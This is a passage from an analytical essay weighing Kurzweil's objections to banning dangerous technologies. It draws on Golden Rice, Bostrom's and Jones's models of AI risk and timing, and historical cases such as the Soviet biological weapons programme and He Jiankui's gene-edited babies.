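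The Philippines approved commercial planting of Golden Rice in July 2021. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also cleared the rice, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*, a notice from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. The approved variety is meant to supply 30 to 50 per cent of young children's vitamin A requirement, much less than Kurzweil promised.

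In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the variety. Greenpeace Southeast Asia and the farmers' network Masipag had brought the case. The Inquirer reported that the court stopped commercial planting of Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant because there was no "full scientific certainty" about their effects. That standard is almost impossible to meet, since no amount of testing makes scientists fully certain that a new crop is harmless, and it leaves out the harm that continues during testing.

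PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to support the two crops had also stopped. But the Philippines had not given up genetic engineering. It had approved 225 other genetic modifications for food, feed, processing or planting, and farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 it approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

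This makes Golden Rice an awkward example for Kurzweil. It shows that restraint can deprive poor children of something useful, but the restraint was narrow, the general kind he preferred to broad relinquishment. Lost benefits are a reason to oppose any ban that stops valuable work, and a broad ban is worse in this respect only because it usually stops more of it.

Masipag also objects to the iron-rich rice. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the network argued that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, and needs social and economic remedies instead of "techno-fixes". It is probably right about the causes, but a government can both raise wages and approve the rice, and an anaemic child benefits from whichever comes first. Legal approval alone would not be enough. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust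 and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which reliable information and confidence that shops would stock Golden Rice most strongly influenced whether people intended to eat it.

### Judging benefits in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could weigh a technology's benefits against its harms before it exists. In a column excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. He thought people could not answer even after decades of living with cars, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies that nobody had built. Dertouzos concluded that society should not give up such technologies before seeing whether "more than our imagination" supported the claims of danger.

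Dertouzos's scepticism about prediction counts against Kurzweil as much as against Joy. If people cannot predict the harms of nanotechnology, they can hardly be sure that it will cure cancer or end poverty. Kurzweil replied in a letter to MIT Technology Review that nobody has to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in letting every college biotechnology laboratory create pathogens. That seems right, but it removes Dertouzos's reason for going ahead, because people who can foresee some dangers and some benefits have to weigh them.

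Dertouzos's advice to wait and see also works only for mistakes that people can correct. A city can ban cars from its centre after finding that they pollute the air, but nobody would be left to learn from a replicator that had destroyed all life. For dangers of this kind, Dertouzos's scepticism therefore supports Joy's case more than Dertouzos intended.

In his rejoinder to Kurzweil, Dertouzos argued instead that faster technology does not automatically help people, and mentioned the growing number of AIDS cases in Africa. Effective drug combinations had existed since the mid-1990s, but they cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. Prices fell to a few hundred dollars after generic manufacturers entered the market, and foreign donors began to pay for treatment on a large scale. More than 30 million people now take these drugs. Kurzweil could fairly say that the drugs had to be invented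 before donors could buy them. Dertouzos could answer that in the years when few Africans could get the drugs, they needed access to them more than they needed further invention.

One of Kurzweil's own forecasts shows how uncertain the benefits can be. In 2005 he thought scientists were close to general antiviral treatments based on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. The first drug of this type reached the market in 2018 and treats a rare inherited disease that damages nerves. Someone estimating in 2005 what benefits would be lost by banning this research should have allowed for the possibility that they would arrive later than expected and go to different patients.

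### A break-even calculation

Kurzweil's argument also omits the risk to the patients themselves. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people waiting for cures, so their interest in faster research has to be weighed against their interest in avoiding such a catastrophe.

Suppose a technology might kill everyone, but would otherwise end all deaths as soon as people introduced it, which is a very generous assumption about its benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75 per cent of those alive. If the delay does nothing to reduce the danger, those people die for nothing. If it lowers the chance of killing everyone by 0.75 percentage points, it saves 60 million lives on average, about as many as are lost by waiting.

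Let *d* be the share of people who die during the delay, *p* the chance of catastrophe if the launch is immediate, and *p′* the chance if it is delayed. An immediate launch leaves a share 1 − *p* alive on average, and a delayed one leaves (1 − *d*)(1 − *p′*). The delay saves more lives when *p* − *p′* is greater than *d*(1 − *p′*), which is close to *d* when *p′* is small. The table uses this approximation.

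| Benefit lost through delay | Length of delay | Share of people lost | Fall in catastrophe risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end to all deaths | 1 year | 0.75% | 0.75 percentage points |
| An end to all cancer deaths (about 10 million a year) | 1 year | 0.125% | 0.125 points |
| A one-in-ten chance of ending all deaths | 1 year | 0.075% on average | 0.075 points |
| An end to all deaths | 10 years | About 7% | About 7 points |
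| An end to all deaths | 50 years | About 31% | About 31 points |

The result for cancer still overstates the harm of waiting, because a cancer patient who dies loses fewer years than a healthy child who dies. Suppose a cure would give each patient another fifteen years, while the average person has forty left. If we count years instead of lives, the break-even figure falls from 0.125 points to about 0.05.

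The result for fifty years probably understates the loss of life, because it uses today's death rate throughout. People alive now would grow older as they waited, and perhaps half of them would be dead by the end. A permanent ban would be much worse, since in this example everyone who could have been saved would die. Kurzweil was describing a permanent loss when he wrote of "canceling" treatments. His argument is far weaker against a moratorium of a year or two.

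Kurzweil gave humanity better-than-even odds, which still allows for a very large risk. At a 40 per cent risk, a ten-year delay that cut the risk to about 35 per cent would do as much good as harm, even if the technology would end all deaths. Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would increase the risk, and if so, that would be reason enough to oppose it without counting the lost cures. But if a ban made people substantially safer, the lost cures might not be enough reason to reject it.

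The calculation so far leaves out people who are not yet born. During a delay, some people die before the technology arrives, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose that 100 billion more people would live if humanity survived, and that each counts as much as someone alive today. The loss from extinction would then be 108 billion lives, and the one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.75.

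### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development* (2003) begins with what looks like an extreme argument for speed, based on how many future lives delay could prevent. The stars in our local group of galaxy clusters radiate enormous amounts of energy that nobody uses. If each of these roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of about 10¹⁴ potential human lives. If advanced computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

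Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay, even though these figures make the loss from delayed medicines that Kurzweil complained about seem tiny. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If people could use these resources for a billion years, one per cent of their value would equal ten million years of use. Bostrom therefore calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

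The argument in "Astronomical Waste" depends on the moral view that creating happy people is good in the same way as helping people who already exist. Many people reject that view and think nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry, because those people might die before the benefits arrive. Kurzweil's appeal to cancer patients is about existing people, so the paper answers him only if future people also count for a great deal.

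### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what people already alive should want. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He thought this a better analogy than Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die each day.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumed, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

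The result is startling mainly because it assumes that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the extension were only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The comparison with never launching also favours speed more than any other, since it counts every death from now on as a result of caution.

Bostrom then let people wait while researchers made the technology safer. In this model, people die at a constant rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one, with *m₀* = 1/40 and *m₁* = 1/1,400 a year. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and shrinks continuously at a rate *r*. A launch after *t* years gives an average remaining life of

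E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch and by 1,400 years. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, then under the formula it is best to launch immediately when the risk starts at 5 per cent, to wait about eight months when it starts at 20 per cent, and to wait a little over nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. If safety work removed half the remaining risk each year, the nine-year wait would fall to about four years, because the work would soon be done. If it removed only 1 per cent a year, it would be best to launch immediately even at a 50 per cent risk, because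 waiting would achieve too little.

Following these recommendations would mean accepting great danger. If safety work makes 10 per cent progress a year, waiting is never worthwhile under the formula once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, however high it was at the start. This is because another year of safety work would then save fewer people than would die during that year.

That balance is sensitive to the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or about 200 million, which is over three times the actual number. Bostrom chose the rate to match the average number of years people have left, but it places too many of their deaths in the first years of waiting. Using the actual rate of 0.75 per cent would lengthen the nine-year wait to about twenty. That is too long, because today's population would age during the wait, so the best answer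 under his other assumptions is probably between nine and twenty years.

Bostrom tested other changes to the model. Caring less about distant years makes people more cautious, because the centuries they might gain count for less. People also wait longer if they value a tenth extra century less than the first. Expecting a much better life after the launch makes them more impatient. In most of these versions, the best delay was still modest unless the initial risk was very high.

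A more elaborate version of the model separates the time needed to develop AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people, from a deliberate pause before using it widely. Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. A pause at that stage would therefore reduce the risk more than an equally long pause earlier. Bostrom summed up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in the model it is often best to pause for a few months or years then, and sometimes best to develop AGI faster to reach that stage sooner.

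He also considered safety tests whose results would help people decide when to launch. In that version, people do better by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing than by choosing a date in advance. Kurzweil's argument treats continuing and stopping as the main alternatives, and leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better evidence.

Bostrom's results also vary between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose from a failed launch and may not survive a long wait, so a cancer patient might reasonably accept a risk that the parents of a healthy child would refuse. This supports Kurzweil's complaint that policy gives too little weight to the sick. But a patient who takes an experimental drug mostly risks her own life, while a technology that might kill everyone also endangers the child.

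An effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom calculated that if people became confident that such a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait fifty years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than they would now face in ten. He did not estimate how likely this was. That omission matters for anyone using his model against relinquishment, because a ban on dangerous AI could leave other medical research free to produce the treatment.

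In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had set aside the analysis that counts future generations. Replying to readers, he wrote that he would not argue that the focus on existing people was correct, or that it was the view he would endorse all things considered. The paper therefore shows how much the answer changes when future people are not counted, and does not withdraw "Astronomical Waste".

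### Jones on growth and existential risk

Kurzweil promised abundance as well as cures, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger each could justify. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that safety can behave like a luxury good. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year of life becomes more valuable as life gets more comfortable. Depending on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls, a rich society may do best to slow its growth or direct research towards saving lives.

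Jones applied this to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep their gains. They should continue as long as another year's growth improves their lives by more than 1 per cent, enough to outweigh the risk of losing everything.

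How long people should use the AI depends on how much they value additional wealth once they are already rich. Jones found that they should use it for 40 years if utility is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way would be about one in three. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, so that relative risk aversion, a standard measure of this, is 2 instead of 1, they should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption would have risen by just over half, at a risk of extinction of about 4 per cent.

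Economists commonly use both values. The promise of abundance may therefore justify a one-in-three risk of extinction or very little risk, depending on a number that nobody knows precisely.

According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's work, people in the model will tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods do, and the danger of dying from AI replaces part of the danger of dying from something else. Kurzweil usually mentioned disease and poverty together, but on this analysis cures give a comfortable society a much better reason to accept risk than abundance does. Poor people have more to gain from growth itself, though part of what they lack is wealth that others already have.

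Jones's basic example also assumes that a year of waiting makes AI no safer, whereas Bostrom's timing model assumes that waiting makes it safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) describes a third possibility, in which growth funds safety. A society may be advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. Faster growth could then increase the danger for a while but shorten the dangerous period, improving the chance of long-term survival. This version of the argument is closest to Kurzweil's own, and it works only if people spend their new wealth on protection.

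## The claim that bans drive research underground

Kurzweil thought broad relinquishment would make people less safe, because research would continue in hiding. On this view, a ban would lack the large safety benefit that might justify losing cures. In *Promise and Peril*, he predicted that abandoned fields would develop underground "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and that terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". In 2003 he told Congress that such people "would have all the expertise".

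The claim has four steps:

1. Some people will defy a ban.
2. They will be less careful than the people who obey it.
3. They can succeed without an open field of research to draw on.
4. Their hidden work will be more dangerous than the whole field would have been in the open.

Every law gets broken by someone, so Kurzweil is almost certainly right that some people would defy a ban, but this proves little by itself. Laws against burglary don't end burglary, yet hardly anyone concludes that they make houses less safe. Kurzweil needs to show that a ban would make people less safe, and that doesn't follow even if those who defy it are reckless, because a few reckless researchers may do less harm in total than a large field of careful ones.

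Kurzweil also did not say what kind of hidden work he meant, apart from mentioning terrorists. A government may continue a forbidden programme in a secret laboratory, which can have plenty of money and staff. A scientist may move to a country where the work is legal, but that scientist isn't hiding and may face stricter rules than at home. A lone researcher or a terrorist group may hide from everyone. Terrorists have the worst intentions but usually the fewest resources.

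### Drexler's version

Kurzweil's warning takes up only a few sentences. Drexler (1986) had made a similar argument at much greater length in *Engines of Creation*, which went through the ways people might try to stop nanotechnology and AI. Individual researchers could refuse the work, but others would do it instead. Campaigners could persuade a country or an alliance to forbid it, but only where the public had political power. He thought the most they could achieve would be to let a more repressive state take the lead.

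He thought a worldwide ban was more promising, but he doubted that anyone could verify it. Inspectors can find reactors because reactors are large, but replicators would be microscopic and AI software has no physical size. Nobody could rule out that "some hacker in a basement" was close to a breakthrough. The remaining option was to impose the ban by force. One power would have to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, watch the whole world indefinitely and restrain itself. If its vigilance ever failed, threats would emerge in secret, and the ban would have prevented open work on defences.

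Drexler, writing during the Cold War, mainly feared hostile governments. Such a government might run its laboratories very carefully and then use what they produced to conquer its neighbours. His argument therefore holds even if violators are careful, as long as they gain an advantage over the countries that stopped, and he expected that advantage to be decisive. In his view, a campaign to stop research that succeeded in most places would be worse than one that failed everywhere, because it would disarm the democracies while their enemies continued the research.

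Drexler still wanted selective, "intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people were ready for them. He also proposed a way to make fewer people want to work in secret. The first developers would give everyone "limited assemblers", which could make houses or computers but not weapons, and could copy themselves only a fixed number of times or not at all. Scientists would get sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. People would then have little scientific or commercial reason to develop nanotechnology themselves. He expected this only to delay independent development, since some people would still want the power that unrestricted machines could give them.

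Narrow bans give fewer people a reason to break them, which is a better argument for them than the one Kurzweil offered. If a government bans a whole useful field, everyone who wants its products becomes a possible customer for illegal work. When only the dangerous designs are banned and safe substitutes stay on sale, most of the remaining violators will be the far smaller number of people who want to do harm.

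Governments may also conduct research in secret when no ban exists. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a scenario in which Japan, Europe and the United States race to develop molecular manufacturing, and its military potential leads to both public and secret programmes. That secret work would not result from a ban, so it would be wrong to blame bans for all secret research.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

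On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its biological research to defensive measures, such as immunisation. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier negotiations had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provided no inspectors.

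The Soviet government broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that it decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new programme based on genetic engineering. It made this decision at about the time it dropped its objections to the treaty. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. The others worked under cover of civilian bodies, including the health and agriculture ministries and Biopreparat, which was supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Outsiders learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992.

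The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most alarming case for anyone who proposes a ban. The United States gave up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly built the largest programme in the world. This is close to what Drexler feared, because the more repressive state took the lead. However, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so falling behind in biological weapons did not leave it defenceless. Drexler thought that a country without nanotechnology would have no comparable deterrent.

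The Soviet case is much weaker as evidence that the ban caused the secret work. Zilinskas traces the programme to a secret order of 1928, more than forty years before Nixon's announcement, so it was already underground. Its expansion had several causes that would have existed without any treaty. Soviet generals thought their country was behind the United States militarily, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969. Soviet biologists also wanted money, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the country's leaders, saw that the generals could provide it. He feared that Soviet biology was falling further behind the West. He reportedly said that the party would not fund ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he had done more than anyone to win political support for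 the programme.

Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB later told Soviet weapons scientists in mandatory briefings that the United States was still developing such weapons, so their country had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the claim about the United States was untrue. An open American programme would have made that claim true, and it would hardly have persuaded the Soviet Union to do less. The treaty failed to stop Soviet work, but it is hard to see how the treaty increased that work.

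Secrecy did make the work more dangerous to people nearby. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. But Soviet weapons scientists had accidents long before the treaty. In 1937 the deputy director of a weapons institute unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died.

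A secret programme also trains people who may later work for someone else. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes continuing worries that other countries or groups might recruit former Soviet weapons scientists. This risk is the closest the Soviet case comes to Kurzweil's picture of dangerous expertise in irresponsible hands, although a superpower trained the scientists.

The treaty was a narrow ban of the kind Kurzweil supported. It left the rest of biology legal, which helped the Soviet programme in two ways. Civilian biology gave the laboratories a cover story, and open research, mostly in the West, supplied the genetic engineering methods that Soviet institutes lacked. If the world had given up all biotechnology, there would have been less to copy, and a large plant for growing bacteria would have been much harder to explain. But a ban that broad would also have been a disaster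 for medicine and given many more governments a reason to cheat. Kurzweil's objection to broad bans assumes, without argument, that the additional cheating would outweigh the loss of cover and outside help.

### Embryonic stem cells

Scientists who disagree with a restriction may work somewhere else. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying an embryo a few days old. Researchers could still create new lines with private money, so the policy was not a ban.

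Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, left California for the University of Cambridge that year. One departure shows little about the whole field, but several researchers have since looked for a wider effect in published papers. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick reported in 2006 that the American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. The decline could partly reflect other countries entering a new field, which would have reduced the American share under any policy.

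Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tried to allow for this by estimating how much research Americans would have done without the restriction. In a 2012 paper they found that American output had fallen 35 to 40 per cent below that level. Most of the shortfall occurred from 2001 to 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators then led a recovery. States also provided money, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research.

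The restriction therefore moved some work and delayed some, but most American research continued, and little of it went to less responsible people. Research that moves abroad can come under better or worse supervision, depending on the country. Britain, where Pedersen went, required a licence from a national regulator for every research project using human embryos, while American scientists with private money faced no equivalent federal requirement. In South Korea, Hwang Woo-suk became famous for claiming to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the results and used eggs from junior women in his laboratory.

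The case shows that a restriction in one country has limited power over a field that other rich countries want to pursue. A government that feared a particular technology would need those countries' cooperation, but it would at least know where the work was going on. The case cannot show whether displaced research becomes more dangerous, because the objection to using these cells was moral and nobody thought they might cause a catastrophe.

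### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born in China from embryos he had edited. He wanted to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to enter cells, so that the girls would resist infection. Chinese guidelines had prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but carried no clear criminal penalty.

His conduct fits the prediction that violators will be less careful. According to the Chinese authorities, his team forged an ethics approval. The consent form given to the parents described the project as AIDS vaccine development. Scientists who examined his data found that the edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and that the girls' cells might not all carry the same changes. There were also simpler ways to protect the children from the virus. A proper review would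 probably have stopped the experiment for any one of these reasons.

Secrecy protected him from review, but he got nearly everything he needed from an active, legal field. He used a gene-editing method that other scientists had published and improved, and he relied on people who worked in ordinary fertility medicine. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and did not make them public.

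He also wanted to be known for what he had done, so he had hired a publicist and prepared videos for the announcement. Scientists who break a rule for recognition may escape detection for a while, but they have to reveal their work to get that recognition. This makes such a rule easier to enforce than one against something that terrorists or armies want.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and convicted two of his colleagues. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also hoped to edit embryos, but the health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. By late 2025 nobody had confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child, although some American start-ups were raising money to study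 embryo editing.

The prohibition failed to protect three children, and hiding the work from reviewers probably made it riskier for them. If the procedure had been legal, each case might have been safer, but there would probably have been many more cases. When a technology mainly endangers the people directly involved, as this one does, a ban can still do a lot of good even if a few people violate it.

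### Aum Shinrikyo

Kurzweil himself used terrorists as an example. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had more money and scientific training than almost any other terrorist group. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. They had also tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, but investigators have not confirmed any victims of those attempts.

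Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security. They judged the group's biological programme a failure and thought its chemical programme had been more capable than its attacks suggested. Accidents were common in both. The leader's authority made it easy to start projects but hard to assess them honestly. Fear of the police repeatedly disrupted the work, even though the police were slow to investigate.

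Kurzweil expected underground work to continue "unimpeded" by regulation. Aum's members ignored safety rules, but hiding impeded them in other ways. They could not openly ask outside experts for help, and they had to move or destroy things when they expected a raid. These problems grow with the size of a project, so they are worst for technologies that need a large staff.

Aum also did its work while biology and chemistry were legal. It recruited graduates from good universities and bought supplies through companies it controlled. Its biological programme still failed, which makes it doubtful that a similar group would soon acquire "a monopoly on deadly expertise" once the universities and suppliers were gone. But Aum is only one group, and its chemical weapons did kill people. Biological equipment and knowledge have also become much easier to obtain since 1995, so Aum's failure is less reassuring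 than it used to be.

The obstacles would be greater for molecular manufacturing, where nobody has any expertise to monopolise. *Goo prophylaxis*, an early mailing-list post, argued that crude replicators would be easy to defeat, and that designing replicators optimised enough to threaten an army would take many engineers a long time. The writer expected open research to at least keep pace with secret projects, unless governments spent large amounts of tax money on the secret ones. If this is right, a small underground group would probably not get very far. A well-funded state might, and it would have no open research to compete with if everyone else had obeyed a ban.

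### When a ban backfires

A ban backfires if the danger afterwards is greater than it would have been without the ban. Three quantities determine this:

danger after ÷ danger before = *s* × *k* × *d*

Here *s* is the share of the activity that remains, *k* is how many times riskier the average remaining unit is, and *d* is the effect of weaker defences. The ban backfires when their product is greater than 1. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the formula.

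| Share remaining (*s*) | Risk per unit (*k*) | Weaker defences (*d*) | Danger after ÷ danger before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times | 1.5 times | 0.75 |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 |
| 10% | 5 times | No change | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 |

If research that continues under a ban is five times as risky, and weaker defences multiply the danger by 1.5, the ban reduces danger by a quarter when a tenth of the work continues and increases it by half when a fifth continues. The break-even share is 1 ÷ (5 × 1.5), or about 13 per cent. Knowing only that "most" researchers would obey is therefore not enough to tell whether the ban would help.

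It also matters why the remaining work is riskier, because closing only the safer laboratories raises the average danger while lowering the total. Suppose there are 90 careful laboratories, each with one unit of danger, and ten reckless ones with five units each. The total is 140 units, or 1.4 per laboratory. If a ban closes every careful laboratory and none of the reckless ones, the average rises to five, and irresponsible people have all the expertise, as Kurzweil warned. But the total falls to 50, and would be 75 even if weaker defences multiplied it by 1.5.

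In this example, the average rises only because the careful people have left. To backfire, the ban would have to do more, such as making the reckless laboratories more reckless by removing inspectors and colleagues who could have restrained them, persuading careful scientists to work in secret, or weakening defences by a factor of more than 2.8. Kurzweil's remark about who would have the expertise does not establish that a ban would do any of these things.

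The result changes if each careful laboratory poses only a tenth of a unit of danger, which makes the original total 59. Closing these laboratories leaves 50 units, and the same loss of defences raises this to 75, 27 per cent more than before. A ban is therefore most likely to backfire when nearly all the danger comes from people who would ignore it and those who would obey it do most of the work on defences. It is most likely to help when the danger comes mainly from accidents in ordinary laboratories. Kurzweil usually wrote about terrorists when he claimed that bans drive research underground, whereas Joy's greatest fear about nanotechnology was an accident.

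The formula adds up expected harm, which can mislead when a single disaster would destroy the world. Suppose 100 projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A ban that leaves ten projects, each with a 25 per cent chance, halves the expected number of disasters from 5 to 2.5. But the chance of at least one is still 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent, so a ban on something this dangerous has to stop almost everyone to reduce the risk much.

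The historical cases don't provide reliable values for *s*, *k* and *d*, but they allow rough comparisons. After the stem cell restriction, nearly all the world's research continued, under supervision that was sometimes stricter and sometimes weaker, so the restriction changed little in either direction. After China prohibited edited babies, very little activity remained, so the risk per case would have had to rise enormously to cancel the benefit. In biological weapons, the Soviet expansion may have added more work than the Americans gave up. That would mean the ban backfired if it caused the expansion, but Zilinskas's account mostly points to other causes.

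### Lost cures and hidden research

In 2003 Kurzweil told Congress that pushing nanotechnology underground "would interfere with the benefits while actually making the dangers worse". These two claims seem to conflict. Research that continues in hiding might still produce cures, and if a ban stops the research, nobody is left to make the dangers worse.

A ban that is only partly obeyed can block a technology's benefits without removing its dangers. If a ban stopped 95 per cent of the medical research in a field but only 20 per cent of the weapons work, patients would lose nearly all the cures and most of the danger would remain. Kurzweil did not spell this out, but his argument depends on something like it.

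Medical researchers would plausibly be more likely than weapon makers to obey a ban. A drug company has to run trials, apply for approval and sell its product to doctors, and it can't do these things in secret. Weapon makers only need a weapon that works, and they have good reason to avoid attention.

The reconciliation also requires that violators be able to make progress after most of the field has stopped. This requirement is harder to meet because it fits badly with the law of accelerating returns. An underground group would have few of the investors and customers on whom that law depends, and most of the projects that Kurzweil expected to lead to nanotechnology would have ended. By his own theory, the group's progress should slow dramatically.

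Kurzweil could answer that permitted research would keep making the banned work easier, or that a late ban could leave nearly finished designs in circulation. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the claim depend on the technology and when it is banned, so neither supports the general prediction that abandoned fields will continue underground. His claim is easiest to defend for secret state programmes, since a government can replace the funding that investors no longer provide.

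The two objections to a ban conflict again when research moves abroad. If American scientists do their work in Britain, patients can eventually use the results, so the ban mostly delays cures. The danger stays about the same, unless the new country is much less careful. An opponent could fairly call the ban useless, but could not also blame it for abandoning millions of patients.

Anyone who adds up the harms of a ban has to assume the same level of compliance throughout. A ban that everyone obeyed would sacrifice the most cures but drive no research underground, while one that almost everyone ignored would sacrifice few cures and leave the danger about the same as before. Kurzweil's objections are strongest together somewhere between these extremes, and he could not add the cures lost under full compliance to the dangers that remain when almost everyone ignores the ban.

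### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) noticed in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* that opponents of reform have relied on the same three arguments since the French Revolution. They argue that a reform will change nothing important (futility), produce the opposite of what its supporters intended (perversity), or endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). Critics of welfare often use the perversity argument when they claim that helping the poor creates more poverty.

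Kurzweil used all three of Hirschman's types of argument against relinquishment. His claim that nobody can stop nanotechnology is an argument from futility, and his warning that bans would drive research underground is one from perversity. His warning that enforcement would require a totalitarian state is clearly an argument from jeopardy, since such a state would threaten political freedom, an earlier achievement. The loss of future cures fits jeopardy less well, because nobody has those cures yet. *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, a later article on Hirschman's scheme, defines jeopardy more loosely as a threat to any other goal, such as economic growth, a definition that would cover lost cures.

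Hirschman thought it difficult to argue that a reform would be both futile and perverse, and observed that different critics usually make the two arguments. A reviewer for Chronicles was not entirely convinced that they contradict each other, and relinquishment shows how they can be combined. A ban may be futile against the terrorists it was meant to stop but greatly hinder the scientists who would have built defences, so the overall result may be perverse. Kurzweil cannot, however, claim both that a ban would affect no one and that it would make the world more dangerous.

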